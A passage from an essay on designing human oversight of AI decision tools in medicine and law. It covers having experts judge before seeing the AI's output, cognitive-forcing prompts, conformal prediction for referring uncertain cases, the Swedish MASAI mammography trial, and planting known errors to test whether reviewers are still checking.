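The AI's opinion should also be independent of the doctor's. In the group that answered first, physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the system to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had not done so. A second opinion is worth less if it depends on the first, so the software should produce its answer before it receives the physician's.

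Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 seconds when they started with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six participants who had not followed the instructions.

### Making people stop and think

A prompt can interrupt a professional who would otherwise accept the output at once. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people wait for the AI's suggestion or decide before seeing it. These reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but the designs that reduced it most got the worst ratings from users. Sterz and colleagues describe such designs as a partial remedy for anchoring that makes people less willing to accept the system.

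Later trials with doctors are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of the pause. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first then read the AI's opinion and had to keep or revise each answer. Their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, but they had received good advice as well as a reason to reconsider. Physicians in the trial that showed accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's recommendations also received both.

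A doctor who sees an "Are you sure?" box 60 times a day will soon click it without thinking. A better prompt would be a question she can answer only by looking at the case, such as which feature of the nodule would have to be different for her to change her mind.

Prompts can also correct the imbalance that makes accepting an output easier than rejecting it. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Oversight of AI, can it work?* (2025), a press release about a research seminar in Germany, reports intense discussion of how to avoid this. One way is to require the same effort for both. If the endocrinologist must write a sentence of reasons to override the thyroid flag, accepting it should require one too. This adds paperwork, but agreeing no longer saves time.

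Prompts will help little if reviewers have no time to think. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of their images, and the experts relied more on the AI's estimates for those images. The experts did not abandon correct assessments more often under time pressure, but when they did abandon one, their final estimate was further from the truth than it was without the limit.

### Sending only uncertain cases to the expert

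Radiologists in breast screening interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Selective referral is meant to make such work less monotonous by sending experts only the cases that seem to need them, which also leaves more time for each case.

The software needs some way to decide which cases those are. One method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. Suppose the thyroid tool assigns each nodule a probability of being a cyst, a benign solid nodule or a cancer. The developer takes 99 past nodules with known diagnoses, none of them used for training, and notes the probability the tool gave to each correct diagnosis. The developer ranks these from highest to lowest and finds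 that the 90th is 15%. The set for a new nodule then includes every diagnosis to which the tool assigns at least 15%.

| Nodule | Cyst | Benign solid nodule | Cancer | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 5% | 2% | Cyst |
| B | 70% | 22% | 8% | Cyst, benign solid nodule |
| C | 45% | 30% | 25% | All three |

The set will contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time if the new nodule comes from the same population as the old ones. When all 100 nodules are ranked by the probability the tool gives to each one's correct diagnosis, the new nodule is equally likely to take any place (ignoring ties). The set contains its correct diagnosis if it takes one of the first 90 places. The 90% rate holds even if the tool's probabilities are inaccurate.

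Sterz and colleagues describe a scheme in which the system decides alone when the set contains a single answer, as for nodule A. Otherwise, an expert chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues report that, for certain tasks, people using such a system were more accurate when they could choose only from the set.

I would not use this scheme unchanged for thyroid nodules. The 90% is an average over all patients. If 50 of 1,000 nodules are cancers, the sets could omit the correct diagnosis for all 50 and still be right 90% of the time, as long as they were wrong for no more than 50 of the other 950. The hospital should therefore calculate a separate cut-off for cancer, using only past cancers. It would also have to recalculate the cut-offs after buying a new scanner, because nodules might look different on it.

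An expert who must choose from the set also cannot correct it. For the one patient in ten whose set omits the right diagnosis, she could not enter that diagnosis even if she knew it. She should be free to choose another answer, although a short list may discourage her from thinking of one. Spitzer and colleagues suspected that their lists of five had this effect.

### Dividing up mammograms by risk score

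The best evidence on allocating experts' attention comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed the women to count interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

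| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives. This is strong evidence that the division of labour works. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but it did not show that the rate was lower.

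Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It rose mostly because screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without screening. Finding them early may save lives, but it may also mean treating some that would never have caused harm. It is reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that low-grade in situ cancers, which are more likely to be harmless, did not increase.

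The trial provides much less evidence about judgment in a single case. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, and only the marks on the image stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading. Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the score as an anchor, hoping that this "beneficial bias" would reduce false alarms in low-risk mammograms and missed cancers in high-risk ones.

The radiologists did not simply obey the system. They were told to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. But the totals don't show whether radiologists examined the low-risk mammograms carefully or cleared whatever the system scored as low. The difference matters most for cancers that the AI misses, which readers often overlooked in the NHS experiment by Taib and colleagues. Such cases could be rare enough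 in ordinary screening that overall results improve even as individual judgment gets worse.

The benefit also seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim detection rates for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, compared with final rates of 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become used to the system and trusted it more. Greater trust helps when the system is right, but it could also lead to overreliance.

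A risk score can also send the wrong cases to a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer. An older version of the model gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would have read the rest alone. (Some of these cancers may not have been visible yet, in which case a second reader would not have helped.)

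In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. A high enough AI score sent the mammogram to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This prevents passive signing at the first reading, since the radiologists have no AI output to approve, but it does not reduce the number of first readings.

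### Letting a pathologist ask what-if questions

A reviewer may suspect that an output is wrong but be unable to find out what it depends on. Plass and colleagues recommend interfaces that let pathologists request explanations and ask "why" and "what-if" questions. They illustrate the idea with software that calculates the Ki-67 index, the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that stain positive for a marker of cell growth. The software would highlight the cells it had counted, and the pathologist could click on any it had misclassified.

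Suppose the software counts 250 positive nuclei among 1,000 tumour cells, an index of 25%. The pathologist notices that 80 of the positive nuclei belong to immune cells and removes them, which lowers the index to 170/920, or 18.5%. Until early 2023, the laboratory routine in the MASAI trial classed 21–30% as intermediate and 20% or less as low, so her correction would have changed the category from intermediate to low. She now knows that the result depends on how the software classifies immune cells, and she has her own reasons for the figure she signs.

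This works well because she can check each cell by eye. It would be less useful for a risk score she could not verify. She might also keep removing cells until the index matched the diagnosis she expected. The laboratory could guard against that by recording her corrections and having a colleague review a sample.

Plass and colleagues propose such interfaces but do not test them. Pathology tools are not always tested with pathologists using them. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compared a prostate cancer system with the unaided consensus of 11 pathologists, but had no group of pathologists who used the system. It acknowledges that its results do not show how pathologists would use, change or reject the output.

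### Planting errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers are still checking by occasionally giving them outputs it knows to be wrong. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The reviewers should know that this happens, but not when.

People relax when they rarely notice a mistake, and planting errors among the outputs they review addresses this. If a tool is wrong in about 2% of cases, a reviewer who checks 500 outputs will encounter about ten real errors, and adding ten planted ones doubles that number. The organisation can also tell her which planted errors she missed, so that she no longer mistakes her own inattention for the tool's accuracy. Sterz and colleagues report that exposing people to system errors in training can help them recognise such errors later.

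A few planted errors are enough to raise suspicion that a reviewer is approving outputs without checking them. Such a reviewer will miss all five planted errors, whereas someone who catches 40% of errors has only about an 8% chance of missing all five (0.6⁵). Measuring how well a reviewer checks takes many more planted errors. Even if she catches 12 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. The organisation should also include correct outputs in the test and count how many she overturns.

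*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, recommends judging oversight by whether people detect and override erroneous outputs. An organisation can count how often they do so only if it knows which outputs are wrong, and planting errors is a quick way to create outputs it knows are wrong. The report also recommends comparing alternative designs and measuring costs, the reviewers' mental workload, and the AI system's performance with and without oversight. For example, a hospital could have staff in half of its clinics judge each case before seeing the AI's output for six months, and plant the same errors in all of its clinics.

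The main risk is that someone acts on a planted error and causes harm. Software must intercept each error before that happens, and it can fail. Managers may also use the results to punish individuals when the real problem is the schedule. The experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice show that planted errors can measure overreliance, but not that a regular supply of them keeps professionals alert for years.

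### A thyroid clinic and a law firm

The thyroid clinic should have the endocrinologist judge first, because she has the patient in front of her, can't look up the answer and has evidence that the tool lacks. She scans the nodule, enters her diagnosis and a rough estimate of the chance of cancer, and then sees whether the tool agrees. In the invented example at the start, the tool flagged 214 of 1,000 nodules that she took for cysts. A second look at those would take about 18 hours at five minutes each, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000.

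Two of the 20 cancers would get no second look, because both she and the tool missed them. The clinic can find out how often this happens only by following up some of the patients on whom she and the tool agreed.

Disputed nodules could go to a team meeting. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, point out that doctors already oversee each other's decisions through senior colleagues' questions and multidisciplinary meetings. They also warn that junior doctors may be reluctant to share their opinions. The endocrinologist should therefore give their reading before the team hears the tool's or the most senior doctor's.

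Selective referral would save the clinic little time because the patient is already there and the endocrinologist has to scan the nodule anyway. Planted errors should not appear during live appointments, where they could frighten or harm a patient. Every few months, the clinic could instead give doctors recorded scans with known diagnoses, including some with wrong flags and some with cancers that the tool appears to have missed.

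A law firm checking citations needs a different design because the lawyer can look up the answer. It would be pointless to record a guess about whether a court decision exists before searching for it. Referring only uncertain citations to the lawyer would be dangerous, because invented ones may look as certain as real ones. Checking a sample is not enough. If one of 23 quotations is false, a lawyer who checks three at random has only a 13% chance of finding it.

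The firm should have someone open every cited decision, find the relevant passage and save it beside the sentence that relies on it. A partner can then quickly see which citations still lack a passage. The firm can also plant an invented case in an internal draft fairly safely, as long as its software blocks filing until someone has removed the case.

Judging first does make sense for catching court decisions that the draft has left out. Before reading the draft, the lawyer can list the authorities and opposing arguments she expects to find. If an important contrary decision is on her list but not in the draft, she will notice. Someone who starts by reading a fluent draft may never think of it.

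### Whether review uses up the time saved

The evidence is mixed on whether careful review uses up the time AI saves. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging a case before seeing the AI's answer added between one and one and a half minutes, or roughly 9% to 15%, to cases that took over ten minutes. The researchers did not time physicians working without AI, so we can't tell whether any saving remained.

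MASAI shows that an organisation can save a lot of work without asking each reviewer to hurry. The 44.2% reduction in reading workload came from dropping second readings of lower-risk mammograms. But this option exists only where two experts previously did the same job, which is uncommon in legal work such as writing briefs.

For other tasks, whether AI is worth using depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a lawyer spends three minutes checking each of 23 quotations, or 69 minutes in total. If AI saved her four hours of drafting, she is still almost three hours ahead. If it saved her one hour, she would have done better to write the brief herself. In that case the objection is correct, but it is a reason not to use AI for that brief. Skipping the check would make the software look worthwhile only because the client, the court and the lawyer's insurer would bear the consequences of the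 errors.
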